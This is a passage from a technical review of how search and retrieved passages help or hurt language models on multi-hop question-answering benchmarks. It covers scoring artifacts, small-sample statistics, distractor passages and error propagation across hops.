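The 7B base agent scored highest on every multi-hop benchmark when each search returned three passages. On 2WikiMultihopQA, it scored 29.6 with one passage, 38.2 with three and 34.3 with five. Jin and colleagues suggest that irrelevant passages mislead the agent when it answers and, during training, discourage it from using search results.

Even a trained agent often answers incorrectly after finding enough information. He, Gutiérrez Basulto and Pan (2025), in *From Sufficiency to Reflection*, trained a 3B model to search and examined its answers to 500 questions each from 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue. GPT-4o judged that the agent had gathered enough information in 114 of its 239 wrong answers on 2WikiMultihopQA (48%) and 127 of 407 on MuSiQue (31%); the paper's text swaps the two percentages. In one case, the agent had to identify which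 of two films had the director born first. It found birth years of 1936 and 1923 but chose the film by the director born in 1936.

### The same comparison in other studies

Three other studies allow the same comparison between answering directly and searching once. He and colleagues tested the 3B model with a different dense retriever (BGE), five passages per search and a 2019 copy of Wikipedia. Zhang and colleagues followed the Search-R1 setup closely, with the 3B model, an E5 retriever, three passages and the 2018 copy. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *R-Search*, tested the 7B model with E5 and five passages. Except on Bamboogle, they searched the Wikipedia collections released with IRCoT, one for each benchmark. The collections for 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue are much smaller than Wikipedia.

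Each cell gives the exact-match score for a direct answer, then the score after one search.

| Study and model | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, 3B | 14.9 → 25.5 | 24.4 → 22.6 | 2.0 → 4.7 | 2.4 → 8.0 |
| Jin and colleagues, 7B | 18.3 → 29.9 | 25.0 → 23.5 | 3.1 → 5.8 | 12.0 → 20.8 |
| Jin and colleagues, 14B | 21.7 → 27.9 | 25.3 → 16.0 | 4.5 → 5.1 | 16.0 → 19.2 |
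| He and colleagues, 3B | 18.0 → 29.4 | 19.0 → 26.0 | 3.6 → 5.2 | 20.8 → 18.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 3B | 13.7 → 14.2 | 21.1 → 7.9 | 1.6 → 2.9 | 4.8 → 7.2 |
| Zhao and colleagues (*R-Search*), 7B | 19.6 → 37.4 | 23.8 → 35.4 | 3.8 → 7.2 | 11.2 → 20.8 |

Search raised the score in 19 of the 24 comparisons. Four of the five losses are on 2WikiMultihopQA, and all four come from the two studies that retrieved three passages from all of Wikipedia. Both studies that retrieved five passages found gains on that benchmark. The two extra passages may not explain the difference, because the retriever or the collection also differed.

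Results for methods that search repeatedly also depend on the setup. With the 7B model, IRCoT scored 13.3 on HotpotQA and 14.9 on 2WikiMultihopQA in the Search-R1 comparison, but 40.4 and 34.2 in *R-Search*. The *R-Search* scores were well above those for a direct answer. FLARE, which lets the model decide when to retrieve, scored 1 to 2 points below a direct answer on both benchmarks in *R-Search*.

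With the 3B model, Search-o1 scored below direct answering on 2WikiMultihopQA in all three studies that tested it. The studies disagree on the other three benchmarks. He et al. found that Search-o1 scored below direct answering on all four, by both exact match and F1, and they attribute this to a 3B model's difficulty following the instructions and writing useful queries. Jin et al. and Zhang et al. found that Search-o1 beat direct answering on all but 2WikiMultihopQA.

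Search raised the accuracy of larger commercial models by about 9.5 points on average in an experiment with Chinese questions. *Benchmarking Chinese Commonsense Reasoning with a Multi-hop Reasoning Perspective* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested Doubao, Kimi and Wenxin on 50 three-hop and 50 six-hop questions. A typical question asks when a Russian physicist died, and identifies him only as a winner of the Nobel Prize in the year Vladimir Putin was first elected president. Each model used its own search tool, and Kimi and Wenxin were tested both with and without an extended thinking mode.

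Doubao gained the most from search, perhaps because it can search in several turns. It had already answered 61% of the full benchmark correctly without search, so a model with a fairly high closed-book score can still gain. Kimi and Wenxin gained less. When their search results contained nothing relevant, they sometimes refused to answer questions they could answer without search. The average gain therefore includes some questions on which search hurt.

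*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, then a leading model, on 2,655 single-hop questions, each with one passage that contained the answer and up to 29 that did not. The model got 56.1% right closed-book and 88.3% with only the answer passage. With 20 or 30 passages, accuracy fell below the closed-book level when the answer passage was in the worst position, near the middle. Poor retrieval can't explain this drop, because the answer passage was always included. Answer format can't explain it either, because Liu and colleagues accepted any response that contained a correct answer.

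None of these comparisons includes the strongest models available at the end of 2026. The most recent one, by Zhang and colleagues, takes its closed-book scores from Qwen2.5-3B, a model from 2024. The results show that search can lower average accuracy on these benchmarks, but not how often it does so with current models.

### Losses that depend on answer format

A change in how a model writes its answers can lower its exact-match score even when its knowledge is unchanged. In the Search-R1 comparison, the 3B model without search scored 24.4 on 2WikiMultihopQA with a direct answer and 2.1 with chain of thought. On the single-hop benchmark TriviaQA, its score fell from 28.8 to 3.2. Chain of thought is unlikely to remove nine tenths of a model's knowledge, and He and colleagues got 21.0 on 2WikiMultihopQA from a 3B model using it. The scores of 2.1 and 3.2 probably come from answers that the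 scoring program could not find or that contained extra words.

Search methods run the same risk, especially those in which the model writes at length before it answers. He et al. also had GPT-4o judge the answers, so we can see which losses depend on the scoring. Each cell below gives the 3B model's exact match score, followed by its score from GPT-4o.

| Method (3B model) | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue | Bamboogle |
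|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 18.0 / 24.2 | 19.0 / 23.0 | 3.6 / 6.0 | 20.8 / 28.8 |
| One search | 29.4 / 43.4 | 26.0 / 29.8 | 5.2 / 8.0 | 18.4 / 22.4 |
| IRCoT | 22.2 / 38.6 | 17.4 / 26.0 | 5.2 / 8.4 | 13.6 / 24.0 |
| Self-Ask | 14.4 / 39.0 | 14.8 / 25.0 | 4.0 / 7.4 | 9.6 / 18.4 |
| Search-o1 | 12.4 / 17.2 | 17.0 / 18.8 | 3.4 / 6.4 | 14.4 / 18.4 |

The search methods score below a direct answer on exact match in ten comparisons. Four of those losses become gains when GPT-4o judges the answers. The largest reversal is Self-Ask on HotpotQA, which scores 3.6 points below a direct answer on exact match but 14.8 points above it with GPT-4o as the judge. The six that remain losses are all four on Bamboogle and those of Search-o1 on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA.

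F1 only partly solves the problem because it also gives long answers low scores. A 20-word sentence that contains a two-word reference answer has a precision of 0.1 and an F1 of 0.18, even if it is correct. Zhang and colleagues report that one search lowered F1 on 2WikiMultihopQA from 24.9 to 11.0, so answers with one or two extra words do not explain all of the loss in their experiment.

This problem is less likely to affect the comparison between Search-R1 and its R1 control. Both models learned from a reward for exact matches, which encourages short answers in the expected form. The 7B agents still beat their controls by 11 to 12 points on 2WikiMultihopQA.

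### Small samples and unstable baselines

On Bamboogle, the 7B model answered 29 of 125 questions correctly with chain of thought (23.2%) and 26 with one search (20.8%). McNemar's test is a standard way to check whether such a gap could be due to chance. It uses only the questions that one method got right and the other got wrong, and calculates how often fair coin flips would divide them at least as unevenly.

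The three-question gap would be the strongest evidence of a real loss if one search missed three questions that chain of thought got right, and chain of thought missed none that one search got right. Even that would be weak evidence, because two equally accurate methods would split three questions that unevenly a quarter of the time. If the methods instead differed on 23 questions and split them 13 to 10, chance would produce a split at least that uneven 68% of the time. A gap on Bamboogle can't pass the usual 5% significance threshold unless it is at least six questions, or 4.8 points.

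In the study by He and colleagues, Search-o1 answered 18 Bamboogle questions correctly, eight fewer than the direct method. That difference passes the significance threshold only if Search-o1 corrected no more than two of the direct method's wrong answers. On the other benchmarks, each with a sample of 500 questions, Search-o1 had 28 fewer exact matches on HotpotQA, ten fewer on 2WikiMultihopQA and one fewer on MuSiQue. Search-o1 therefore did worse on all four benchmarks, but the one-question difference on MuSiQue adds little evidence of a consistent pattern.

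In the Search-R1 comparison, the 7B model loses only 1.5 points on 2WikiMultihopQA, but that figure is based on many more questions. If Jin and colleagues used the whole development set of 12,576 questions, the loss is about 190 answers, too many to explain by chance in which questions were included.

Differences between experiments are a larger source of uncertainty. With one search on 2WikiMultihopQA, Jin and colleagues got 22.6 from the 3B model and Zhang and colleagues got 7.9, although they describe nearly the same setup. Closed-book scores vary too. On Bamboogle, a 3B model answering directly got 3 questions right in one study, 6 in another and 26 in the third. These scores don't involve retrieval, so the most likely cause is a difference in prompts or in how the programs extract answers. Search appears to hurt on Bamboogle only in the study where the model got 26 right. Against a closed-book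 baseline of 3 or 6, every search method that He and colleagues tested would have shown a gain.

### Lucky guesses

A model that knew nothing could score about 25.5 on 2WikiMultihopQA by guessing on the comparison and bridge-comparison questions. These make up 51% of the dataset (98,149 of 192,606), and in the examples that Ho and colleagues give, the answer is always yes, no or one of two names in the question. They also balanced the yes and no answers, so a model that always says yes gets half of the yes/no questions right.

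That is very close to the 24.4, 25.0 and 25.3 that the 3B, 7B and 14B models scored with direct answers. On TriviaQA, where guessing is much less useful, the same models' scores rose with size from 28.8 to 53.1. A large part of the closed-book score on 2WikiMultihopQA therefore seems to come from lucky guesses. The calculation is rough, however. Ho and colleagues moved every question that a single-hop model could solve into the training set, so the development set may have a different mix of questions.

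Search can lower a score that depends on guessing even while it gives the model more knowledge. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of two-way questions and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is

k + (1 − k) / 2

With k = 0.1, the model gets 55% of the questions right. Suppose search raises k to 0.4, but the model answers "can't tell" whenever the passages don't settle the question. Its accuracy then falls 15 points to 40%, even though it has the answers to four times as many questions.

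A single search that returns three passages often won't provide enough evidence for an answer on 2WikiMultihopQA, where 21% of questions are of the bridge-comparison type and need four passages. This may be part of why one search lowered scores on the dataset in the studies that retrieved three passages and raised them in the studies that retrieved five.

The models may not respond to missing evidence by abstaining. Kimi and Wenxin abstained in the Chinese experiment, but Joren and colleagues found that several large models abstained less often with retrieval than without it. The main results of these studies combine comparison and bridge questions. Separate scores would show how much of the accuracy loss comes from models guessing less often.

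Guessing matters less on the other benchmarks. Asai, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Retrieve Reasoning Paths over Wikipedia Graph for Question Answering*, count 1,487 comparison questions among the 7,405 in HotpotQA's development set. Even if all of them had only two possible answers, guessing would add at most 10 points to the score. On MuSiQue it would add very little, since the models that Trivedi and colleagues trained without passages scored near zero. A single search never lowered the score on HotpotQA or MuSiQue in the six comparisons above.

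### Old reference answers

The benchmarks' reference answers are only as current as the sources they came from. HotpotQA's come from an October 2017 copy of Wikipedia. If a fact has changed since then, a system that searches the live web can give the correct current answer and be marked wrong.

Rewording an article can make a reference answer outdated even when the fact hasn't changed. Asai and colleagues give the example of a SQuAD question about where Kenya ranks on an index of perceived corruption. The reference answer is "low", because the article said that Kenya ranks low on the index. Editors later rewrote the sentence to say that Kenya has a high degree of corruption, so a system that reads the new version and answers "high" gets no credit. A collection can also be too old for a question. Natural Questions includes searches about television programs from 2018 that can't be answered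 from a 2017 copy of Wikipedia.

2WikiMultihopQA takes its facts from Wikidata and its passages from Wikipedia, which could disagree, so Ho and colleagues checked that the articles contained the Wikidata values. For a question about which of two people was born first, for example, each person's article had to contain the birth date. The reference answers therefore agreed with the supplied passages when the team built the dataset, though a later copy of Wikipedia may differ.

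Outdated reference answers are unlikely to explain the losses in the Search-R1 comparison. Its passages come from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, about a year newer than HotpotQA's, while Qwen2.5 appeared in 2024 and was presumably trained on more recent text. If a fact changed after 2018, the passages are more likely than the model's memory to match the old reference answer, which favors search.

With a live search engine, the bias can go the other way, because the results may be newer than both the reference and the model's memory. You et al., whose models used live search, reduced this risk by rejecting any question step whose answer changes over time. For example, they rejected a step that asked for the current US president but accepted one that asked for the 47th.

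## Distractors: irrelevant passages that mislead

Retrievers rank passages by how well they match a query, and a passage can match closely without containing the answer. The harm such a distractor does depends largely on how it relates to the question. For the invented question "In which city was the architect of the Varnholt Opera House born?", one gold passage names Marta Lindqvist as the architect, and the other gives her birthplace, Uppsala. The table shows one invented distractor of each main kind, starting with the one least related to the question.

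| Kind of distractor | Invented passage | Wrong answer it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Random text | European eels travel thousands of kilometres to spawn. | None |
| Same topic | Many architects of opera houses trained in Stockholm. | Stockholm, weakly |
| Same entity, wrong relation | Marta Lindqvist studied in Copenhagen and lived there until she died. | Copenhagen |
| Wrong entity, right relation | Erik Lindqvist, architect of the Varnholt Concert Hall, was born in Gothenburg. | Gothenburg |

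Most hard distractors belong in the last two rows. Each of those passages contains a city and part of the fact the question asks for, so a careless reader can mistake the city for the answer. A distractor can also interfere with the first hop. For example, a passage about the opera house's structural engineer matches the building in the question but not the relation, and a model that mistakes the engineer for the architect will look up the wrong person's birthplace.

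Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *How Easily do Irrelevant Inputs Skew the Responses of Large Language Models?*, built three increasingly strong kinds of distractor for single-hop questions such as "In what city was Julius Erving born?" (New York City). The mildest kind was about a different person and city, such as a passage saying that a Bonaparte lived in Baltimore. The next kind joined a paragraph about Erving to a separate paragraph about Baltimore. For the strongest kind, GPT-4 Turbo wrote a passage linking Erving to Baltimore, for instance through a memorable game he played there. The strongest kind misled models more often than the mildest, and adding more irrelevant passages made the problem worse.

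In that experiment, passages about the wrong entity did less harm than passages about the wrong relation, but Bonaparte is easy to distinguish from a basketball player. An architect with the same surname and a building in the same town would be harder to distinguish from the right one, so the last two rows of the table have no fixed order.

The relatedness of distractors also matters on two-hop questions. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) describes a test in which distractors were placed between the first-hop and second-hop passages. Accuracy fell, and fell further when the distractors shared a topic with the first-hop passage.

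### The distracting effect of a passage

Sorting passages into kinds doesn't show how strongly a particular passage misleads a particular model. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, define a score for that. For a question q and an irrelevant passage p,

DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

The model is told to answer a question from a passage, or to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage doesn't contain the answer. The passage's distracting effect is 1 − P, where P is the probability that the model outputs "NO-RESPONSE". For example, if P is 0.15, the distracting effect is 0.85.

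To compute a passage's distracting effect, Amiraz and colleagues first check that the passage is irrelevant. They discard it if it contains the reference answer or if a second model judges that it implies the answer. They then give the question and the passage to the model under test and measure the probability it assigns to "NO-RESPONSE". This takes little compute because the model doesn't have to generate any text.

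A passage can also score high because the model ignores the instruction and answers correctly from memory. Amiraz and colleagues reason that this would raise the scores of all passages for a question about equally, so they use the score mainly to rank passages for the same question. But they also label passages hard if they score above 0.8 and weak if they score below 0.2, using the same cutoffs for every question, so some "hard" passages may score high only because the model already knows the answer.

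The labels still predict how much a distractor lowers accuracy. On Natural Questions, seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters answered 78.5% to 84.1% of questions correctly when given only the gold passage. Adding one weak distractor to the gold passage lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 percentage points, while adding one hard distractor lowered it by 5.9 to 11.5. Even the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, which lost the least to a hard distractor, lost 5.9 points.

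In one example, the question is which movie has the song "On the Road Again", and the gold passage names *Honeysuckle Rose*. The distractor says that many people incorrectly believe the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Given both passages, Falcon-3-3B answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*. The distractor scored 1.00 with that model and 0.04 with Llama 3.3 70B. Models largely agree on which passages are the most distracting, but the effect of a single passage can vary widely between models.

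Irrelevant results from stronger retrievers mislead more. Amiraz and colleagues found that the distracting effect was greatest at the top of the ranking and declined further down, and that reranking increased it among the top five. This is a selection effect, because a stronger retriever rejects passages that are easy to recognize as irrelevant. The irrelevant passages that remain look most like an answer, and they tend to look like one to the reader too.

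A better retriever can still improve the whole system, because it also finds the gold passage more often. In the experiments by Kashani Motlagh and colleagues, reranking helped Llama correct more wrong answers without overturning a larger share of right ones. The result from Amiraz and colleagues is about the harm per irrelevant passage, and a better retriever may return fewer irrelevant passages.

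A retriever does not always find the most distracting passages. Amiraz and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write several kinds of distractors. Those that stated a wrong answer with a disclaimer, such as "may have been", misled Llama 3.1 8B most on average, and those that only discussed a related topic misled it least. Retrieval with reranking produced the most distracting passage for more questions than any other single method, but another method produced a more distracting one for about 48% of questions.

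### The claim that random text helps

Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024) brought the distinction between related and random passages to prominence with an experiment in *The Power of Noise*. They gave models the gold passage for each of 10,000 questions from Natural Questions and added either related distractors or random passages from Wikipedia. The related distractors were those the retriever Contriever ranked highest among passages without the answer. These are the accuracies of Llama 2 7B with the gold passage directly before the question.

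| Passages added to the gold one | Related distractors | Random passages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| 1 | 42.8% | 48.6% |
| 4 | 38.0% | 52.2% |
| 14 | 41.2% | 58.6% |
| 18 | 37.8% | 55.9% |

Adding a single related distractor cut accuracy by about a quarter, from 56.4% to 42.8%. When the distractor came from ADORE, a retriever trained to reject hard distractors, accuracy fell slightly further, to 40.7%. With 18 related distractors, Llama 2 scored 37.8% when the gold passage was next to the question and 18.0% when it was in the middle of the context.

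Most of these scores are still well above the closed-book level, which was 11.2% for Llama 2. Another model, MPT, did worse with the passages than without them, scoring 10.0% with the gold passage in the middle of eight related distractors and 12.1% closed-book.

The results with random passages were more surprising. Adding one lowered Llama 2's accuracy, but adding 14 raised it to 58.6%, about two points above its accuracy with the gold passage alone. MPT's accuracy rose by 36% in relative terms, while Falcon's fell. In a more realistic test, Cuconasu and colleagues gave Llama 2 four retrieved passages, which might or might not include the answer. Adding 15 random passages raised its accuracy from 18.7% to 25.3%. Reddit posts and strings of random words also helped. The researchers suggest that the extra text may keep a model's attention from collapsing onto too few words.

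Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, reproduced these gains and then traced most of them to how the original experiment collected answers. That experiment asked for at most five tokens, let models decline with "NO-RES", and cut off every response after 15 tokens. It also gave the instructions as plain text instead of in the chat format the models had been trained on. The revised set-up used the chat format, allowed 100 tokens, and dropped the five-token limit and the option to decline. Each cell below gives accuracy with the gold passage alone, then with 14 random passages added.

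| Model | Original prompt and limits | Revised prompt and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 60.9 → 61.0 | 81.3 → 78.9 |
| Llama 3 | 14.6 → 67.9 | 87.0 → 85.1 |
| Mistral | 75.9 → 72.4 | 85.7 → 84.4 |
| Falcon 3 | 71.3 → 68.6 | 85.7 → 83.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | 59.6 → 52.3 | 87.1 → 86.8 |

Under the original prompt, Llama 3 scored 53 points higher with random passages added, apparently because they made it less likely to output a placeholder instead of an answer. With the gold passage alone, 73.6% of its outputs were placeholders, such as a row of underscores followed by a reminder to extract five tokens. With a prompt that didn't cause this failure, random passages lowered the score slightly. With a differently worded instruction, Qwen2.5 still gained about two points, but none of the other four models scored higher with 14 random passages than with none.

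The harm from related distractors has held up better, though its size is less certain. Mazuryk and colleagues reproduced the harm under the original prompt but tested only random passages under the revised one, so some of the 14 points Llama 2 lost to a single related distractor may also come from badly formatted answers. The losses of 6 to 11 points Amiraz and colleagues measured with newer models are probably a better estimate of its size.

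Other work gives the random-text claim little support. *Toward Optimal Search and Retrieval for RAG* (2024) reports that extra passages lowered Mistral's correctness on ASQA at every level of similarity to the question, and that the size of the drop had no clear link to similarity. This also counts against the idea that more similar passages always do more harm.

### NoisyBench

The models in these experiments mostly answered without reasoning at length first. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models that do reason at length before answering. Its benchmark, NoisyBench, adds irrelevant material to 2,766 questions from 11 datasets, which cover question answering with retrieved documents, reasoning, alignment and tool use. Each question comes in four versions: clean, with 100 random documents, with 20 unrelated chat histories, and with hard distractors. The scores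 on MuSiQue were as follows.

| Model | Clean | Random documents | Random chats | Hard distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 87.3 | 85.0 | 84.9 | 37.4 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 82.0 | 73.7 | 69.4 | 45.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 80.0 | 69.0 | 72.3 | 67.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0 | 74.0 | 69.4 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 75.0 | 64.0 | 63.5 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 70.0 | 68.0 | 60.4 | 16.2 |
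| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 60.0 | 45.0 | 47.2 | 8.1 |

The clean input presumably includes the gold passages, since models score close to zero on MuSiQue without them. The scoring is also more lenient than exact match on one attempt, because Lee and colleagues report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. They set k to 8 for benchmarks that don't specify a value. If that applies to MuSiQue, Gemini-2.5-Pro failed all eight attempts on more than half of the questions with hard distractors.

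Gemini-2.5-Pro had the highest score on clean input and lost only 2.3 points with random documents, but it lost 49.9 with hard distractors. gpt-oss-120b lost 11.0 points with random documents and 20.7 with hard distractors. DeepSeek-R1 did almost as badly with random documents as with hard distractors. A good score on clean input, or even with random documents, is therefore weak evidence that a model will cope with passages that resemble the question.

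The ranking also changes between datasets. On the SealQA questions in NoisyBench, hard distractors lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's score by only 1.6 points and gpt-oss-120b's by 22.8, whereas on MuSiQue Gemini-2.5-Pro lost more. These models don't seem to have a general resistance to distractors that one benchmark can measure.

Some of the figures need caution. In the main results, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking scores 22.2 on MuSiQue with hard distractors. The same model scores 46.5 on the same test when Lee and colleagues use it as the untrained baseline for their training method, which rewards a model for picking out the useful information. This 24-point gap is larger than many of the differences between models.

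The paper's headline drop of up to 80% depends on its use of the harmonic mean, in which one very low score can outweigh ten good ones. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the score on one tool-use task fell from 10.2 to 0.8 with hard distractors, which accounts for much of the 80.6% drop. With an ordinary average of the same 11 scores, the drop is about 45%.

Among Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, larger models resisted distractors better. The largest improvement came between 4 and 8 billion parameters, but the 14B and 32B models did almost equally well.

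### Longer reasoning and agents

Lee and colleagues found that longer reasoning was associated with lower accuracy when hard distractors were present. They generated five answers to each question, sorted them by length and compared the accuracy of the shorter and longer ones. With hard distractors, the longer answers were less accurate on every benchmark and for every model in the comparison. On clean MuSiQue questions, the longer answers were more accurate.

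The comparison is between answers to the same question, so differences in question difficulty can't explain the result. But it doesn't prove that the extra reasoning caused the errors, since a model that is already confused may write more before it answers. Another analysis points to confusion, because models used more reasoning tokens and got fewer answers right as distractors became more similar to the question. Longer distractors did not lead to longer reasoning, so the models were not just processing more text.

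Lee and colleagues found a similar reversal when they ran the models as agents, in a workflow that let them plan in several steps and use tools such as a retriever and a calculator. The agents beat the plain models on clean input but did worse than the plain models when the input included random documents, random chats or hard distractors.

Lee and colleagues suggest that the workflow encourages a model to treat whatever is in its context as evidence. A wrong idea from a distractor can enter the plan, come back at later steps, and prompt searches that bring in more irrelevant text. The experiment doesn't separate these causes. It also added the noise to the agent's input, whereas a search agent collects its own distractors and can sometimes get rid of a bad result by writing a better query.

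### Distractors from real searches

The fall from 87.3 to 37.4 on NoisyBench doesn't depend on synthetic text. For MuSiQue and the other two retrieval datasets, NoisyBench uses the distractors that came with the original benchmarks, and those on MuSiQue are paragraphs from Wikipedia. For the reasoning, alignment and tool-use tasks, Lee and colleagues had Gemini-2.5-Pro write long distractors meant to make each problem harder without changing its answer. A retriever might never return anything like these texts, which is a reasonable objection to the results on those tasks.

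MuSiQue still uses distractors chosen for their resemblance to the question. *SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses live search results. Six researchers spent eight months writing natural-sounding questions that lead Google to return conflicting or unhelpful pages. About 72% of the questions are in a category that includes multi-hop reasoning, counting and reading charts. Seal-Hard, the larger of the two main sets, has 254 questions. These are some of the accuracies on it.

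| Model | Without search | With search | How it searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.4% | 11.0% | Google results in the prompt |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 13.8% | 11.8% | Built-in search |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0% | 20.5% | Built-in search |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.9% | 60.2% | Built-in search |
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 63.8% | Built-in search |

With search, DeepSeek-R1's right answers fell from 57 to 28, so search must have overturned at least half of the answers it had right. The loss was concentrated where the model's memory was good. Accuracy fell from 32.9% to 15.2% on questions whose answers never change, but rose from zero to 5.4% on questions about 2025. Search results that were merely unhelpful did about as much harm as those that mixed right and wrong answers, lowering R1's accuracy by 11.8 and 11.1 points respectively. The size of the overall loss is uncertain, however, because another table in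 the paper shows R1 falling only from 19.3% to 15.4%.

GPT-5 gained 26 points on the same questions, so results that mislead one model may not mislead another. Some of the difference comes from how the models searched. R1 received whatever a direct Google search returned, whereas GPT-5 could use ChatGPT's search tool. GPT-4.1 gained 5.5 points with the built-in tool but lost 0.4 when it received Google results in its prompt. Pham and colleagues tested the GPT-5 models after publishing the benchmark, so they can't rule out that the models found the questions and answers online.

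Pham and colleagues kept revising each question until several models failed on it, so these figures don't show how often an ordinary search hurts. Five researchers with unlimited use of Google averaged only 38.8% on a sample of 50 questions, compared with 28.0% for OpenAI's o3, the best model in that comparison. The researchers averaged 50.4% when they were given five pages, one with the right answer and four with misleading or conflicting information.

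SealQA also tests longer reasoning more directly, by varying the reasoning effort setting on OpenAI's models. On the smaller set of 111 questions, o4-mini answered 7 correctly at low effort, 6 at medium and 5 at high, while o3 answered 13, 19 and 16. The number of correct answers did not rise steadily with effort, but differences of a few questions are too small to show that extra effort did harm.

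### Number of documents and length of text

More distractors also mean a longer input, and the two effects are hard to separate. LongSeal, a third version of SealQA, gives a model one page with the answer and 12, 20 or 30 retrieved pages without it. When the useful page came first, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 24.0% with 12 distractors, 6.3% with 20 and 3.9% with 30. It scored 9.1% on the same questions without any pages, so it did worse with 20 distractors than with no retrieval, even though the answer was in its context. But the average input also grew from about 28,000 tokens to 70,000, and either change could have caused the drop.

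Levy and colleagues avoided this problem in their MuSiQue experiment by filling the space left by each removed distractor with more text from the remaining articles. Having fewer documents helped the larger versions of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 more than the smaller ones, while Qwen2 scored best with 8 and 10 documents.

When Levy and colleagues gave the models only the gold passages, without filling the remaining space, scores were well above those in any of the full-length versions. The damage therefore comes partly from the amount of text and partly from the number of documents it is spread over. For a system with a fixed token budget, this favors longer extracts from fewer articles, provided those articles include the ones it needs.

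The experiment doesn't completely isolate the number of documents. Replacing a distractor with more text from another article also changes what the model reads, and the new text may be less misleading than the old. The same problem affects the finding that larger models improved as random documents were added. When there were few documents, much of the filler came from the gold articles and was about the question's subject, but random text replaced it as documents were added. The models may have improved because they had less related filler to read, which would fit the other evidence even if random text itself doesn't help.

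*The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) varied the kind of passages while keeping their length and approximate number fixed. The gold passage was surrounded by filler or random passages, and a growing share of these was replaced with hard distractors that BM25 had retrieved from Wikipedia. GPT-4o-mini checked that none of the hard distractors contained the answer. In inputs of 128,000 tokens, the first 10% of hard distractors caused a large part of the drop in accuracy on all four datasets, including HotpotQA. For Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions, that first 10% caused 58% of the total drop, compared with the 10% expected if every hard distractor did equal harm.

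Gao and colleagues explain the curve by the way attention works. A model divides a fixed amount of attention among all the words in its context, so text that resembles the question takes attention from the gold passage. If hard distractors make up a share s of the distracting text, the attention left for the gold passage is

A(s) = 1 / [1 + (1 − s)a + sb + c]

Here a is the pull of the distracting text, relative to that of the gold passage, when the distracting text is all filler, b is its pull when it is all hard distractors, and c is the pull of everything else, such as the instructions. Since b is larger than a, attention to the gold passage falls as s rises, and it falls fastest at the start. Suppose a is large, b is 33 times a, and c is negligible. Replacing the first 10% of the filler with hard distractors then reduces attention to the gold passage by about 76%. Replacing the remaining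 90% removes only another 21% of the original amount.

The formula describes attention, and accuracy may not follow it exactly, but it helps explain why partial filtering brings little improvement. In further tests, Gao and colleagues found that removing some of the hard distractors helped mainly because it shortened the input. Accuracy recovered substantially only when almost no hard distractors were left. In an input of this size, however, 10% is roughly 100 passages, far more than the three or five that most search systems on the multi-hop benchmarks retrieve at a time.

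The harm distractors do can also depend on where the gold passages appear in the input. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026), which uses MuSiQue and another multi-hop benchmark, NeoQA, reports that distractors lowered Ministral-8B's performance by 7.7% when the gold passages were at the beginning and by 11.0% when they were in the middle. On LongSeal, by contrast, GPT-4.1-mini did about equally well wherever the useful page was placed, but 30 distractors still lowered its accuracy.

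## How an error at one hop spreads to the next

In a bridge question, the answer to one hop becomes part of the search for the next, so an early mistake can determine everything the system reads afterwards. Take the invented question about the birthplace of the Varnholt Opera House's architect. A search agent might go wrong like this:

1. The agent searches for the architect. The top passage says that Henrik Dahl designed the opera house's roof trusses, which is true, but Dahl was the structural engineer.
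2. The agent takes Dahl to be the architect and searches for his birthplace.
3. The retriever returns a biography of Dahl, which correctly says that he was born in Malmö.
4. The agent answers Malmö. The real architect, Marta Lindqvist, was born in Uppsala.

Every passage the agent read was true, and the second search found exactly what the query asked for. Checking the claim that Dahl was born in Malmö against the biography would reveal no error. The second search probably missed the passage about Lindqvist's birthplace because the query didn't mention her. The misreading at the first hop therefore looks like a retrieval failure at the second. An outdated first passage, such as one naming an architect whom the city later replaced, can lead the agent to search for the wrong person in the same way.

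Nguyen Phu, Nguyen Quang and colleagues (2026) report a case from MuSiQue in *HyperProve*. Their system splits a question into sub-questions and uses each answer, along with the facts that supported it, to steer the next search. For one four-hop question, the correct chain is California, Samuel Brannan, Sacramento, Rio Linda. The system got California right but then accepted Francis J. Banfield, a plausible answer that the evidence did not support. That error led it to New York City and then to New Jersey, which it gave as the final answer. The later passages fitted together well but had little to do with the question. Lee and colleagues suspect that a similar process explains why agents did worse than plain models on NoisyBench's noisy inputs.

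### A simple model of a chain

As Trivedi and colleagues reasoned when they designed MuSiQue, a system that gets each hop right with probability p gets through all k hops with probability pᵏ. At p = 0.8, it completes three hops 51% of the time. This treats every error as final. Suppose instead that the system corrects a share r of its errors before they do any damage. Each hop then ends well with probability p + (1 − p)r, and

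success = [p + (1 − p)r]ᵏ

The table shows the results for p = 0.8. With r = 0.5, each hop succeeds 90% of the time, and all three hops succeed 73% of the time.

| Hops | No recovery | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 2 | 64% | 72% | 81% |
| 3 | 51% | 61% | 73% |
| 4 | 41% | 52% | 66% |

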